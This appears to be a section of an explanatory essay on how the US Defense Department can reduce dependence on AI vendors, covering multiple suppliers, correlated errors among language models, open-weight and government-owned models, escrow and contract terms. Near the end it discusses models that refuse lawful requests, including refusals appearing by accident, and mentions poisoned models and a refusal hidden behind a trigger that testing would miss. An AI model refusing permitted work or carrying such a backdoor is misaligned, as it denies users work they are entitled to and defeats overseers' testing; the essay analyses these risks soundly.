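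Meanwhile, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began deploying a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, in April 2026, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin took the government's interest in it as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. That interest also shows that leaving a vendor is harder when its model can do something that rival models can't.

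### Several vendors

The department's remedy is to buy from more companies, and it has named eight suppliers for its classified networks. This protects it well against losing any one of them. If Google withdrew, most Gemini users could switch to ChatGPT or Grok within days, provided the department had already approved those models for the same work.

Having several suppliers protects the department less if they object to the same thing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a court brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity. Their employers did sign contracts with the department, but the brief suggests that Anthropic's concerns are not unique to it. Having more suppliers also doesn't help if the government frightens some away. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that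 US firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Using several vendors might also protect against wrong answers, if their models make different mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers proposed a similar safeguard for conventional software. Separate teams would write the same program, and the system would choose its output by majority vote, on the theory that the teams would make independent errors.

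John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile defense system, which had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

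The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs should have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. Some cases were harder than others, and programmers who had never met got the same ones wrong.

Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply the following average results for a million tests:

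| Arrangement | Failures |
|---|---|
| One program | About 700 |
| Three programs voting, as measured | About 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | About 1 |

A buyer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected the almost perfect system in the bottom row. The real system was 19 times better than a single program, which is a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than that buyer would have expected.

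Language models probably have more in common than those students' programs did, because their training text overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33 percent on questions with four options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models improved.

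Suppose the department asks two models the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 50 wrong. Suppose also that 20 of the questions are ones that both get wrong. At the 60 percent rate, they would give the same wrong answer to 12:

20 × 60% = 12

A user who compared the answers would see the models disagree on 38 of the first model's 50 mistakes, and could look those up. The other 12 would seem especially trustworthy because the models agreed. If errors were independent, the models would agree on fewer than one mistake in the thousand. A second model therefore helps find answers that need checking, but agreement between models should not replace a person's check where a mistake could kill somebody.

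### Open-weight and government-owned models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The department could keep a copy on its own computers indefinitely. The developer would have no remote access to that copy, and the department could train out unwanted refusals itself, although such training can also change other answers.

The developer may still set conditions on a model's use. Meta prohibited military use in the terms for its open-weight Llama models, then made an exception for US national security agencies in November 2024. The developer also decides whether to make another version and whether to publish it. A department that relied on one open-weight family could be left with an aging model and no successor, much like the Navy with Windows XP.

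Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what the developer did in training, so a poisoned open-weight model could be as dangerous as a poisoned closed one. An enemy could also download the same open-weight model the military uses and look for weaknesses for as long as it liked. With a closed model, the enemy would have to go through the vendor's service, and the vendor might notice.

A government-owned model would give the department control of the weights, the training and the next version, without a vendor's usage policy. But the department would then have to keep up with companies that spend enormous sums on training and compete for the same engineers, and the department's record with large custom software projects is not encouraging. It would also lose the millions of civilian users who find faults before the military encounters them.

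The government could more realistically build a smaller model for a narrow job, such as sorting sonar contacts, than a rival to frontier models. The job would change slowly, the military has the best data for it, and testers could specify what the model must achieve. If the department built its own model for general office work, where models improve quickly and most mistakes do little harm, it would probably pay a great deal for an inferior product.

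### Escrow and contract terms

In software escrow, a vendor deposits its source code with a third party, who gives it to the customer if the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting the product. The customer can then maintain the program without the vendor, like the projects in Clark's study that bought the source code outright.

Escrow is less useful for an AI model than for conventional software. Escrowed weights would let the department keep running the version it has, which helps if the vendor hosts the model and then disappears. If the department already has a copy on its own network, it mainly needs the legal right to continue using it. To produce the next version, it would also need the training data, the training software, a very large number of chips and people who know how to use them. Depositing the weights also creates another copy that a foreign intelligence service could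 steal.

Contract terms can settle some of this in advance. A contract could let the department keep a delivered version after the agreement ends, guarantee a minimum period before the vendor retires a hosted model, and require help with a move to another vendor. Anthropic offered that help voluntarily, but a vendor in financial trouble might not. Federal purchasing rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the license offered to the public, to the extent that license is lawful and meets the government's needs, so the department would have to ask for these custom terms and presumably pay for them.

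The "any lawful use" clause removes the vendor's contractual limits, so an officer no longer needs to call the company for an exception. The clause does not change what the model has learned to refuse. A vendor that has signed it has less reason to train the model to refuse more requests, but new refusals can still appear by accident, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

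The clause could also deprive the department of useful information. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons partly as a statement about what the product can reliably do, like the maximum load printed on a crane. The department could get that information without accepting a prohibition by requiring vendors to report the uses for which their own tests found a model unreliable. Commanders would still decide whether to use the model, but they would know about those results. Reporting would not address Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, which is about whether the government should do it at all.

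The department could write a performance specification for refusals, of the sort Perry wanted in 1994. It might require that a model refuse fewer than one in 1,000 lawful requests from a military test set. By the same rule as for rare failures, testers would need to see no refusals in about 3,000 varied requests to show this with 95 percent confidence.

They could repeat the test on every new version and keep the old one if the new one failed. This would catch a model that the vendor's training had made more cautious, whether by accident or as a matter of policy. The test would probably miss a refusal that the vendor had deliberately made to appear only in response to a trigger.
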